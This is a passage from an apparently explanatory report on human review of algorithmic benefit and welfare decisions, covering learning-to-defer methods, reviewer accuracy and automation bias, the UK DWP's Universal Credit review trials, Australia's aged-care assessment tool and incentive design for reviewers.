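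Such a system should make as few errors as possible, where an error is a case the model keeps and gets wrong, or one it defers and the person gets wrong. This is hard to train for because most training methods improve a model through many small adjustments, and a small adjustment usually doesn't change the number of errors. In 2020 Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag derived a smooth substitute for the error count. They treated "defer" as one more possible answer, next to "grant" and "deny". For each past case, training raises the score of the right answer, and also that of "defer" if the person got the case right. The trained system then chooses the answer with the highest score. Mozannar and Sontag proved that minimising the substitute leads to the same decisions as minimising the number of errors, at least in the ideal case of unlimited data and a flexible enough model.

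The resulting system defers to the person whenever they are at least as likely to be right as the model. This is the rule above with the cost of review set to zero, which Pugnana and colleagues say is the usual assumption in this research. It would be a bad assumption for a benefits agency, because a half-hour review that lowers the chance of error by a tenth of a percentage point costs $25 and prevents only $2 of expected loss.

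Developers can train the deferral rule together with the model, or train the rule afterwards and leave the model unchanged. Training them together lets developers focus the model on the cases people find hard. Training the rule afterwards is more realistic for an agency that bought its model from a contractor and cannot retrain it.

Training a system to choose which cases a person sees requires people's decisions on many past cases, which are expensive to collect. In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) reduce this expense by consulting one expert or none on each training case. They report the same accuracy as the standard method with less than 40 percent of the consultations. The savings apply only while the system is being built and don't reduce reviewers' workload afterwards. The method also needs training cases whose correct answers are already known.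 A benefits agency has few of these, because it usually learns that a denial was wrong only if the claimant appeals or an auditor checks the case.

### Information that only one of them has

Deferral hands the whole decision to either the model or the person, which can waste what the other knows. Pugnana and colleagues illustrate this with a case that has four possible answers and depends on two yes-or-no facts. The model sees one fact and the expert sees the other. Each can rule out two answers but has to guess between the other two, and so is right half the time. No deferral rule can do better, because whoever decides is still missing a fact. If the expert passes her fact to the model, the combined system is right every time.

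In a benefit claim, for example, the model may have wage records from several employers, while the reviewer learns by phone that one of them reported the wrong dates. Pugnana and colleagues therefore train a second model that takes the expert's information as an input, and they use the budget rule to decide when to ask for it. In tests on synthetic and real expert data, this did better than deferral when experts could supply more than just an answer.

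Information for the reviewer can be worth buying too. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses both the expert and what extra information the expert receives. A source is worth buying when it reduces the expert's expected loss by more than its fee. In the invented agency, a $10 check with an employer would be worth $20 if it lowered the reviewer's chance of error from 2 percent to 1 percent.

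### Reviewers whose accuracy changes

Most deferral systems treat h as a fixed property of the reviewer. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, known as specificity, fell from 82.74 percent in the early morning to 71.70 percent in the late morning. Even in the simple task of labelling small photographs, nine people who had passed the attention checks became more than ten percentage points less accurate in the second half of their session.

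A change of this size can reverse the decision to send a case to a person. If a benefits reviewer's error rate rose from 2 percent to 12 percent over a morning, then by the end of it the model would be the safer choice for a claim it has a 10 percent chance of getting wrong.

Mou and colleagues built a system that estimates a reviewer's current reliability from her recent record of right and wrong answers, and defers to her less when she is doing badly. They tested it on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, and report that it consistently beat standard learning to defer. The reviewers in all three tests were simulated. The photograph simulation followed the accuracy curves of real people and the X-ray simulation modelled a radiologist's working week, but the changes in reviewer accuracy in the hate-speech test were invented. The system also needs feedback on whether the reviewer's recent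 decisions were correct. The researchers tested late, wrong and missing feedback, but a benefits agency may wait months for an appeal to show that a reviewer made a mistake one morning.

### How the selection changes the reviewer

The cases a system defers can affect how well people decide. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) applies three deferral methods to four datasets. Models tend to be unsure about categories they have rarely seen, so they defer these disproportionately. In a set of chest X-rays, the rarer category made up 3.21 percent of the training images, but systems with a target of deferring a tenth of all cases deferred 38 to 48 percent of that category. When the researchers removed most examples of one category from the hate-speech training data, its share of the deferred messages rose from about half to about 90 percent.

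They then gave 226 people, recruited online, 150 pictures of galaxies to sort into "smooth" and "non-smooth". One group got an even mix, and the other two got nine pictures of one kind for every picture of the other. People classified smooth galaxies correctly 72 percent of the time with the even mix, 62 percent when most of the pictures were smooth, and 79 percent when few were. The same happened with non-smooth galaxies, so people did worst on whichever kind they saw most.

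The researchers suggest that participants expected a more even mix. In the lopsided groups, the longer participants had been giving the same answer, the more likely they were to be wrong when they changed it. Raw accuracy was 75 percent with the even mix and about 65 percent with the lopsided ones, but the overall difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The well-supported finding is that the mix changes which cases people get wrong.

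For a benefits agency, then, h depends partly on the deferral rule. Reviewers who get mostly correct denials might start to overturn some of them because so many in a row seem suspicious. Studies of airport screening and mammography suggest the opposite error, that reviewers might miss the few wrong denials, because people looking for something rare tend to miss it. Sorting galaxies for a small payment is not much like deciding whether a family gets its benefit, so I wouldn't expect either result to carry over exactly. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling reviewers about the uneven mix, which is easy to try, and an agency could check whether it helps.

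### Four ways to choose the cases

An agency without the data for learning to defer can use a simple selection rule instead. The table compares four such rules in the invented agency, where the model wrongly denies 2,000 claims. It assumes that 1,200 of those errors are among the 5,000 denials with the lowest model confidence. It also assumes that reviewers catch 80 percent of the errors in the files they read, which is more optimistic than the 50 percent assumed earlier, and that they never overturn a correct denial.

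| Design | Files read | Staff hours | Errors corrected | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person reads every claim | 100,000 | 50,000 | 1,600 | 400 |
| A person reads 5,000 random denials | 5,000 | 2,500 | 400 | 1,600 |
| A person reads the 5,000 least certain denials | 5,000 | 2,500 | 960 | 1,040 |
| The model grants claims, and a person decides every denial | 20,000 | 10,000 | 1,600 | 400 |

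In the same 2,500 hours, reviewers correct 960 errors if they check the denials the model is least certain about, and 400 if they check denials chosen at random. But if the model is uncertain because the evidence is thin, reviewers may struggle with those files too. If they caught only a third of the errors in them, they would correct 400, the same number as with random selection.

Reading the other 15,000 denials would take another 7,500 hours and correct another 640 errors. Each correction would take almost 12 hours on average and cost about $590, well below the $2,000 loss it prevents. On these numbers, the agency should hire enough reviewers to read every denial. Until it does, selecting the uncertain ones is a good way to use the staff it has.

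The last design lets the model grant a claim but never refuse one. It corrects as many wrongful denials as having reviewers read every claim, but takes a fifth of the reviewing time, and 80,000 people get their money without waiting for a reviewer. It also fits laws that mainly cover adverse decisions. The remaining 20,000 claimants have to wait, and they would wait longer if the queue were long.

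The design looks especially good here because the invented agency never grants a claim wrongly. A real agency would sometimes do so, and no reviewer would see those grants. People who learned what the model accepts could tailor their claims to it. Honest claimants can suffer too, because an agency that overpays them may later demand the money back, as happened to thousands of people in Michigan. An agency using this design therefore needs some check on grants, particularly large or repeated ones.

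What the reviewer does with a proposed denial also matters. If she decides the claim herself, the model only speeds up the easy grants. If she mainly confirms its recommendation, the model still largely determines who is denied, and automation bias may bring the catch rate well below 80 percent.

### Confident errors and unreliable scores

When reviewers read the least certain denials, 1,040 errors remain. Reviewers saw and missed 240 of these. The other 800 are among the 15,000 denials that no one read because the model was confident about them, so better reviewers cannot correct those errors.

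When a model is confident but wrong, the cause is often bad data. Its confidence score measures how clearly the recorded facts point to an outcome, and those facts may be wrong. If an employer files someone else's wages under a claimant's number, she will appear to have earned too much to qualify, and nothing in the record will lower the model's confidence. Michigan's averaging of quarterly wages produced many errors of this kind.

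The scores can also be misleading. A score is well calibrated if it matches how often the model is wrong, so that about one in ten claims with a stated error probability of 10 percent is an error. Suppose every stated probability is half the true one. A claim with a 6 percent chance of error then shows 3 percent, falls below the 3.25 percent threshold, and stays with the model when it should go to a reviewer. However, halving every score does not change the order of the claims, so reviewers who work down a ranked list until their hours run out will still read the right files.

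Scores that are wrong for one group do more damage. Suppose 2,000 of the 15,000 confident denials went to people with irregular earnings, and the model gives each a 1 percent chance of error when the true figure is 20 percent. The resulting 400 errors are half of all the errors among the confident denials. Reviewers could correct 320 of them in 1,000 hours, but the low scores put these files near the bottom of the list. These claimants are therefore among the least likely to get a review, even though they are among those who need it most.

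An agency can find this problem only by reviewing some confident denials as well as the uncertain files. Reviewing 500 confident denials chosen at random would take 250 hours and turn up about 27 errors. That is few corrections for the time spent, but it would show that roughly one confident denial in twenty is wrong. The agency should repeat the check whenever the rules or the claimants change, because scores that used to be accurate may no longer be.

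### The British trial and the burden of selection

In the examples so far, review gives claimants another chance before they lose a benefit, but being selected can also be a burden. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a machine-learning model that helps choose which Universal Credit claims to examine in its Targeted Case Reviews, which check whether people already receiving the benefit are getting the right amount. Universal Credit is the main British benefit for working-age people on low incomes.

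*Targeted Case Reviews* (Tomlinson, Kasoulide and colleagues, 2023) reported that the department planned to spend about £450 million on the programme at first and to review 2 million cases in five years. The department had 887 reviewers and was considering almost 6,000. The paper described a "risk-based system" that assessed every claim more than six months old and suggested which to review. But in December 2024 a minister told Parliament that the department did not use algorithm-driven risk scoring to select cases, according to Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2024), a copy of the official record. Both accounts could be right if officials picked broad categories of claim without scoring each one.

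The UK Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that helps officials decide which Universal Credit claims to review first. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that, according to the department, a member of staff will always make the decision on a selected case. The department also says that some of the selection criteria must remain confidential to protect the benefit system. Its concern about fraud is reasonable, but confidentiality means that a claimant may not learn why the department picked her.

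A review takes effort even if it changes nothing. Big Brother Watch, a civil-liberties group, says in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* that the Department for Work and Pensions demands documents from claimants with minimal explanation. *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026) draws on interviews with 22 people who had been through a review and concludes that the scheme raises significant questions about fair process. Interviews with so few people can show what goes wrong in a review, but not how often it happens.

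According to IBTimes UK, the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, found that only 21 percent of reviews identify a payment error. At that rate, 1.58 million of 2 million reviews would find no error. The figure describes the review programme, not the new model's accuracy.

The department can answer that the reviews have saved £1.7 billion, by its own estimate, and that better selection would spare people pointless checks. If a model raised the share of reviews that find an error from 21 to 42 percent, the department could find the same number of errors with half as many reviews. It could also keep the number of reviews the same and find twice as many errors, so whether claimants benefited would depend on which it chose.

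The deferral rule can take account of this burden. If b is what the review costs the claimant in time, worry and delay, the agency should review a case only when

(m − h) × L > c + b.

Suppose the invented agency asked each claimant for documents, at a cost to the claimant of $75. A review would then have to prevent more than $100 of expected loss instead of $25. The 5,000 least certain denials would still be worth reviewing, with an average gain of $384. The other 15,000 have an average gain of about $85, so reviewing all of them would no longer be worthwhile. An agency that can check a file without contacting the claimant avoids most of this added cost.

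The burden may also fall unevenly. The department already uses a model to screen requests for Universal Credit advances, which are early payments to new claimants. According to Counsel's *Good decision making*, developers trained the model on past fraudulent claims, and it refers requests above a risk threshold to staff. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that an internal analysis from February 2024 found statistically significant disparities in referrals and outcomes by age, disability, marital status and nationality.

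Groups may differ in how often their requests contain errors, so a difference in referral rates alone does not prove that a model is unfair. It is more worrying if staff clear people referred from one group much more often than people referred from another. Past investigations can also distort the training data. If officials used to check one group more closely, they will have found more fraud in it, and a model trained on their findings will refer more people from that group for checks.

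The department defends the advances model by saying it is about three times better than a control group at identifying high-risk requests, according to Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits*. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how the department chose the control group, and a model can find more fraud overall while burdening some groups unfairly. The IMA, which monitors the rights of EU citizens in the UK, looked into the concerns about nationality and closed the matter in August 2026 with no further action, according to its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026).

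In October 2026 Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, asked the department how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals it had upheld, and how the rates differed between protected groups. The department replied that it does not use such models to refer claims directly for fraud investigation (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). That is compatible with the trial, because a Targeted Case Review is not a fraud investigation, but the reply included no figures for any group.

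## Setting up the review so that the person can change the outcome

In the invented agency, reviewers who catch 80 percent of the errors in the 5,000 least certain denials correct 960 of them. If they catch only 20 percent, they correct 240 in the same 2,500 hours. Careful reviewers would correct more than 240 in files picked at random, so a poor review can cancel the gain from choosing the files well.

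### What the person is there to do

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and W. Nicholson Price II argue that lawmakers often put a person into an automated process without deciding what that person is there to do. They distinguish several possible roles: correcting errors, taking over when the system breaks down, giving reasons for the decision, treating the people affected with dignity, answering for the result, slowing the process down, or just keeping someone employed.

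Someone who does one of these jobs well may do another badly. An official who cannot change the model's decision can still treat claimants with respect by listening patiently, but she cannot correct errors. An official who signs for the result may take the blame for errors she had no way of finding. The invented agency mainly wants its reviewers to correct errors, so it has to give them a way to find errors and the authority to change decisions.

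It also has to specify which errors the reviewer should look for. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) offers a template for describing an oversight task and illustrates it with a model that scores job interviews. The model may misjudge applicants when the audio is poor, or discriminate against those whose first language is not English. The overseer has to assess individual scores, check that the model works properly for applicants as a group, and look for discrimination. The group-level checks require figures on many applicants, which a reviewer who sees one file at a time doesn't have.

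### What the reviewer needs

A reviewer needs six things to correct errors in individual cases, and an outsider can usually tell when one is missing.

| The reviewer needs | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|
| Authority | The screen offers no way to record a different outcome, or the reviewer can only refer the case to someone else |
| Time | Staff close files faster than anyone could read them |
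| The underlying file | The reviewer sees a score and a summary but not the claim form or the wage records |
| Information the model lacked | Reviewers never contact claimants or employers |
| Competence | Reviewers cannot name the rule that decides the case, or nobody has checked their qualifications |
| Freedom to disagree | An override takes extra forms or a manager's signature, while agreement takes one click |

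Suppose a reviewer needs ten minutes to read a claim and another twenty to ring an employer about a doubtful wage record. If her manager expects 40 files in an eight-hour day, she has 12 minutes for each. That is enough time to read the file but not to ring anyone, so she will catch errors that show on the page but miss most of those that come from bad data. An auditor could detect a target like this from a log of how long each file stayed open, though an open file doesn't prove that anyone was reading it.

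A reviewer who has only the model's data has a very hard task, because she must predict better than the model from the same information. Ben Green (2022) points out in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that agencies adopt models because they predict better than the staff, and then ask the same staff to check the predictions. If the reviewer can ask the claimant for a payslip, she may not need to predict anything, because the payslip may settle the question.

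*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of competence, expertise in the subject and training in detecting failures in AI systems. An agency probably needs people who know the benefit rules to review single claims, while specialists in AI failures would be more useful for finding a fault that affects thousands of files. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that training include cases in which the system is known to be wrong, and that overriding the system not harm reviewers' careers. The second recommendation is difficult to follow where managers judge staff by how many cases they finish.

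### The Australian aged-care tool

Australia's government deliberately took away its assessors' authority. Since November 2025, its Support at Home programme has used a digital questionnaire, the Integrated Assessment Tool, to decide how much subsidised care older people receive at home. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers, then one algorithm sets the level of funding and another sets the person's priority in the queue. Like Michigan's fraud system, the tool applies fixed rules, according to the national audit office (ANAO) page *aged care single assessment system*.

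The programme has eight funding levels, worth between A$10,731 and A$78,106 a year. An error of one level can change a person's funding by A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. Experts chose the scoring by estimating how much support each set of answers implied. There is no public evidence that anyone checked those estimates against the care people turned out to need.

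An assessor who thinks the result is clinically wrong cannot replace it. Against expert advice, the government removed the power to override results because it wanted them to be consistent for thousands of people. But if the rules underrate dementia, for example, they will do so for everyone, and assessors who notice cannot correct it. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) reports that assessors still prepare the support plan and approve some services, within the algorithm's limits. One family complained that their mother, who had a progressive neurological illness and considerable needs, faced a wait of ten to eleven months.

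Older people could ask for a review afterwards, and about 800 had done so by April 2026. Aged Care Guide gives the outcomes of 541 requests. Reviewers upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132. Another 215 people withdrew, and 102 had no legal standing. Reviewers therefore changed or set aside 59 percent of the decisions they ruled on, although the assessor who had met the person could not change the result. The error rate among all results may be much lower, as with the reversal figures in *Mathews*.

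On 26 October 2026 Iain Anderson, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, reported that the health department's administration of the system was unreasonable. He wrote that a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent", according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. One of his ten recommendations is to change the law so that assessors can override the algorithm. He did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically right, and asked for an independent evaluation to do so.

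The report also found that the department had not verified that all assessors held the clinical qualifications the rules required, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*, which summarises the Guardian's coverage. Letting unqualified assessors override the algorithm might make some results worse, so the government would have to fix both problems.

The government has so far preferred referral to override. In July it announced that assessors could refer results they thought were wrong to the department, but Anderson doubted this would be enough. On 16 October it announced closer review of certain decisions, and EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that a review route for exceptional circumstances should open in January 2027. Referral preserves consistency better than override because one office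 decides all the disputed cases. But the older person has to wait again, and the official who decides has presumably never met them.

An opposition senator, Anne Ruston, has introduced a bill that would let assessors change the result and give everyone assessed since November 2025 the right to a new assessment, according to HelloCare (2026). Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* describes a Senate committee's later recommendation to change the law immediately to allow overrides at the point of assessment. Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026) also reported the recommendation on 26 November. The government's own independent review is due in the first half of 2027.

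### Automation bias in experiments

Giving assessors the power to override does not guarantee that they will use it well. Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. People may overlook a problem because the system raised no alert, or follow the system's advice despite contrary evidence. A benefits reviewer makes the first error if she overlooks a missing wage record that the model did not flag, and the second if she confirms a denial even though she has payslips from the claimant that contradict it.

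Expertise offers reviewers limited protection against wrong advice from a machine. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites 2020 research in which dermatologists became less accurate after seeing a wrong answer from an AI system. In Lyell and colleagues' experiment on electronic prescribing, errors rose by 56.9 percent when the software wrongly indicated that a drug was unsuitable for the patient.

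In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues tested whether people do better if they judge a case before seeing the machine's answer. They recruited 150 people in Spain online and gave each of them three criminal cases, with seven witness statements per case. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating agreed with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. One group saw the rating, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgment. The other group gave their own judgment before seeing the rating.

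When the AI was wrong, 66.2 percent of the people who judged the case before seeing the AI's rating got it right, compared with 36.8 percent of those who saw the rating first. But many of the people who judged first abandoned their correct answer when they then had to confirm or change the AI's rating. Only 43.2 percent of them were right at that point, compared with 34.2 percent of the other group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

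Only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the machine's wrong rating, while 58 corrected it. The other 67 chose "medium", which counted as wrong because the witnesses pointed clearly one way. A benefits reviewer usually has to either grant or deny, so we can't tell from the experiment what these participants would have done in that job.

Agudo and colleagues repeated the test with 260 people and nine cases, of which the AI got three wrong. They removed the more ambiguous witness statements, so the right answer was easier to see. When the witnesses suggested innocence, people who judged first rated the defendant's guilt at 18.1 out of 100 on average, and people who had seen the wrong rating put it at 28.2. When the witnesses suggested guilt, the averages were 79.8 and 70.8. The advantage of judging first disappeared again once everyone had seen the AI's rating: 31.3 percent of those who judged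 first then got all three cases right, compared with 29.5 percent of the others.

Judging first may also make people less accurate when the AI is right. In the first experiment, 63.2 percent of people who saw the AI's correct ratings first got both of these cases right, compared with 35.1 percent of those who judged first. The larger second experiment found no significant difference. The participants were online volunteers with nothing at stake, reading short statements about invented crimes, so the exact percentages would probably not carry over to a benefits office.

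Officials at work may agree with a system much more often than these volunteers did. Staff in Catalonia's prisons disagree with RisCanvi, which rates prisoners' risk of reoffending, only 3.2 percent of the time, although just 18 percent of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. Agudo and colleagues cite these figures as a sign of excessive agreement, but the agreement rate covers all prisoners, while the 18 percent covers only those rated high-risk. The high agreement rate could therefore come from staff accepting many correct low-risk ratings.

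### Experiments with risk scores

In a 2019 experiment, Green and the computer scientist Yiling Chen studied how people use scores that predict what a defendant will do. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, participants who saw the algorithm's prediction were more accurate than those who did not, but clearly less accurate than the algorithm alone. Participants also followed the algorithm more readily when it rated a Black defendant as high-risk or a white defendant as low-risk.

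In another 2019 experiment, Green and Chen asked people to estimate, from 0 to 100, how likely defendants were to miss their court date or be arrested before trial. Those who made an estimate, then saw the algorithm's and revised their own were more accurate than those who saw the algorithm's estimate first or never saw it. This seems to conflict with Agudo and colleagues' finding that the benefit of judging first did not last.

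The two experiments measured different things, though. Green and Chen measured accuracy across all their cases, and an algorithm that is usually better than people will improve their average even if it sometimes misleads them. Agudo and colleagues looked separately at the cases the AI got wrong, which show whether people catch its errors. In the final step, Green and Chen's participants revised their own estimate, while Agudo and colleagues' participants had to confirm or modify the machine's. People may hold on to their own opinion better when it is the one on the screen, but neither experiment tested that directly.

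Some people are hardly influenced by an algorithm's prediction. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that participants who had first made their own prediction changed it in only 7 percent of cases after seeing the algorithm's. The researchers had told them that the algorithm was right 68 percent of the time. This independence is valuable only if people are right when they disagree with the algorithm.

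### When people improve on the model

Judges often override risk scores and make decisions worse. Green cites studies from several American jurisdictions in which judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, which led to more detention. The judges were also often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score. But *Man and machine* cites research from 2025 in which a subset of judges outperformed the algorithm's recommendations, so an average for all judges can hide those whose overrides improve decisions.

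*Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in which child-protection staff decided which families to investigate for possible child abuse or neglect. Investigation rates differed less by race, ethnicity, gender and socioeconomic status when staff used an algorithm than when they decided alone. The differences were also smaller than they would have been if the algorithm had decided alone, although the researchers calculated that result rather than observing it. Staff using the algorithm also seemed to reduce health disparities more than the algorithm alone, but that difference was not statistically significant.

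Green himself mentions an evaluation of a similar tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-protection staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. They can consider the allegation that prompted the call as well as the score, which probably helps. Participants in laboratory studies usually get a short description of a defendant and cannot find out more. The difference between the judges and the child-protection staff is harder to explain, because judges have extra information too. The judges may be using their discretion to pursue another aim, such as avoiding blame if someone they release commits a crime.

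These results suggest that a reviewer can reduce discrimination, but we can't safely assume that she will. A smaller gap between groups is also not the only test of fairness. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a company that hires staff using an AI system whose provider has chosen a statistical measure of fairness. The company's overseer has to protect applicants' rights under EU discrimination law, which has relied more on context than on statistics. She could therefore be right to reject a recommendation that meets the provider's standard. If the company counts only departures from that standard as errors, it would record her correction as a mistake.

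### Choosing the screen and the workflow

Asking for the reviewer's judgment first is the best-tested of the common remedies. Green and Chen, Agudo and colleagues, and Buçinca and colleagues have all tested it. In the study by Buçinca and colleagues, people choosing which ingredient in a meal to replace made fewer mistakes when they committed to an answer before seeing a wrong one from an AI, but no group that saw wrong advice avoided automation bias completely. Since reviewers may abandon a correct judgment after seeing the AI's answer, the agency should save their first judgment and send disagreements to a second person. Agudo and colleagues propose a similar process in which a person decides, the AI gives a second opinion, and someone else examines any discrepancy.

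At the invented agency, hiding the model's recommendation would conceal nothing, because reviewers would know that all 5,000 files in their queue are recommended denials. To make the reviewers' first judgment independent, the agency would have to mix in some claims that the model recommends granting. Reviewing 1,000 of these would take another 500 hours, though a real agency would also find some wrongful grants among them.

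Written reasons take time too. If a reviewer spends three minutes noting which fact or document decided the case, each file takes 33 minutes instead of 30, and the 2,500 hours cover about 4,545 files. Reviewers will still catch at least as many errors overall if the note raises the catch rate by a tenth, for example from 20 to 22 percent, even if the files that nobody now reads contain as many errors as the rest. The agency should ask for the same note whether the reviewer agrees or disagrees. Some agencies, including Allegheny County's, have required a written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides. This has the same drawback as the consultants' plan in Michigan, and Green lists it among the practices that researchers still need to evaluate.

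Reviewers may be less inclined to follow a program when they know how often it is wrong. Grgić-Hlača and her colleagues thought that the 32 percent error rate they reported had probably had this effect on their participants. A confidence score for a single file can have the opposite effect. The invented agency's model is far too confident about people with irregular earnings, so displaying its score would encourage the reviewer to relax on the very files where she should be careful. The agency would do better to show how often past reviewers found errors in similar claims.

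Green cites experiments in which explanations of an algorithm's predictions did not help people use them better and sometimes made people trust wrong recommendations more. In one case, even explanations unrelated to how the algorithm worked had this effect. Information about how a model worked also made people worse at noticing its mistakes. A link to the wage record behind a denial is probably more useful than a paragraph about the model's reasoning, because the reviewer can check whether the record is right.

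The evidence for rotation is indirect. Moving reviewers to other work after a couple of hours might help with the falling accuracy that Mou and colleagues describe and the uneven mix of cases that Pesenti and colleagues tested. It could also reduce expertise, since a reviewer who has seen fifty claims from seasonal workers knows what usually goes wrong with them. An agency could test rotation by trying it with half its reviewers and comparing the two halves' accuracy on some files with known answers.

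### Green's case for institutional oversight

Green doubts that improvements like these can make human review a reliable safeguard. He collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other official texts that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, fourteen stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". These seven suggest that reviewers should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information, but none defines precisely what counts as meaningful.

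Green finds two flaws in these policies. The first is that most of the evidence suggests people cannot do what the policies expect. Besides the experiments, he cites police in London who believed that facial-recognition matches were right three times as often as they were. The second, which follows from the first, is that if people wrongly believe a reviewer will catch the errors, governments can adopt bad algorithms with less opposition and blame the reviewer afterwards. When Detroit's police arrested a man after a false facial-recognition match, their chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, though he had himself admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green thinks the people who chose to use the system bear more of the responsibility than the detective.

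The second flaw is hard to dispute, but the first depends more on the task. Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions about what people will do, where nobody can look up the right answer and the reviewer often has no more information than the model. Whether an employer reported the wrong wages is a question about the past, which a reviewer can often settle with a phone call. Green's argument is therefore weaker for a benefits reviewer who has the file and time to check it, though it applies fully to one who gets only a score and 12 minutes.

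Green would keep human review but require agencies to justify the whole arrangement before they use it, in two stages. In the first, the agency explains in writing why the algorithm is suitable. He would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by the police. For the rest, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and how far the algorithm can be trusted. A trustworthy algorithm may largely make decisions that need little discretion, while an untrustworthy one should have no part in decisions that need a lot. In cases between these two, people should decide unless research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions.

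The agency also has to show that its reviewers can do their job. Green suggests starting with experiments on members of the public, which are quick and cheap, then running experiments with the staff who will use the system, and continuing to monitor it after launch. In the second stage, the public or an elected body examines the evidence and must approve the plan before the agency can go ahead. His model for cities is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires the city council's approval before a department uses surveillance technology.

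The invented agency could run such a test before launch by giving its reviewers 500 old claims with known answers. If they caught only 20 percent of the errors, the agency could not honestly present them as a safeguard. It would have to give them more time or better information and test them again. Australia's government launched its aged-care algorithm without a trial, as senators learned at a hearing. The department pointed to consultations, but the ombudsman found that these had concerned earlier versions of the tool.

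But approval in advance doesn't help the person who is wrongly denied today. If reviewers passed the test with a catch rate of 80 percent and the public approved the plan, 1,040 of the 2,000 wrongly denied claimants would still go without their benefit. A majority may also accept errors that fall on a small group, and benefit claimants can seldom outvote it. Green could reply that an individual right to review also leaves most of these people without help, since many never ask for a review, and that stopping a bad system early protects even those who would not have complained.

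He is right about that, but it is a reason to have both. An older Australian whose funding is one level too low needs someone who can correct it this month, and an inquiry that reports in 2027 cannot do that. Green's worry that better review makes a bad tool look respectable is most serious when the tool would be unjust even if it made no mistakes, as he believes police facial recognition would be. A program that checks whether people qualify for a benefit does most of its damage through errors, so a reviewer who corrects them removes much of the harm. If the agency also publishes how often its reviewers disagree with the model and how often they turn out to be right, the public can better judge whether to keep the model.

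## Giving reviewers a reason to look for errors

A reviewer with the authority, the time and the whole file can still approve the model's recommendation after a glance. Her supervisor sees what she decided but not how carefully she checked. If the model is right 98 percent of the time, a reviewer who approves everything unread is also right 98 percent of the time, and one who catches half of the errors is right 99 percent of the time. The careful reviewer saves one claimant in every hundred from a wrong decision, but the two reviewers' records look almost the same.

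### Why paying for accuracy becomes so expensive

As a model makes fewer errors, an employer has to pay people more to keep looking for them. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Wharton's summary of their research, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, an employer might therefore sensibly delay adopting a better model, give up human review and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable model because it keeps people engaged.

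In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) work out how fast the pay must rise. In their setup, the model errs on a case with probability p. The reviewer chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which costs her c(e), and catches any error the model makes with probability q(e). The final decision is wrong only if the model errs and she misses it, so her accuracy is 1 − p(1 − q(e)).

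In their simplest example, q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, so an effort of 0.5 catches half the errors and costs her 0.125. Suppose the agency pays her R for each correct decision. Her expected gain is

R × (1 − p(1 − e)) − e²/2.

Suppose a reviewer earns R for each correct decision, the model errs with probability p, and her effort e is the chance that she catches an error. More effort raises her expected pay at the rate Rp and her burden at the rate e, so she stops where e = Rp. If p is 0.02, the agency must set R at 25 to get an effort of 0.5. She is then right 99 percent of the time and earns 24.75 per case on average. She would earn 24.50 by approving everything, so nearly all her pay comes from the model's accuracy.

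| Model's error rate | Reward per correct decision | Expected pay per case at effort 0.5 | Expected pay per case for no effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 4.75 | 4.50 |
| 2% | 25 | 24.75 | 24.50 |
| 1% | 50 | 49.75 | 49.50 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 499.75 | 499.50 |

Yin and colleagues prove that this happens under any rule that ties pay linearly to accuracy. To sustain a given level of effort, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/p. Checking only a random sample of the reviewer's decisions doesn't help, because she is still most likely to be right without trying.

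The result assumes that payments cannot be negative. If the agency could pay her 0.50 for each correct decision and fine her 24.50 for each wrong one, she would choose the same effort for an average of only 0.25 per case. But few people would take the job on those terms, because each mistake would cost them the pay from 49 correct decisions, even if they could hardly have found it.

### More elaborate payment rules

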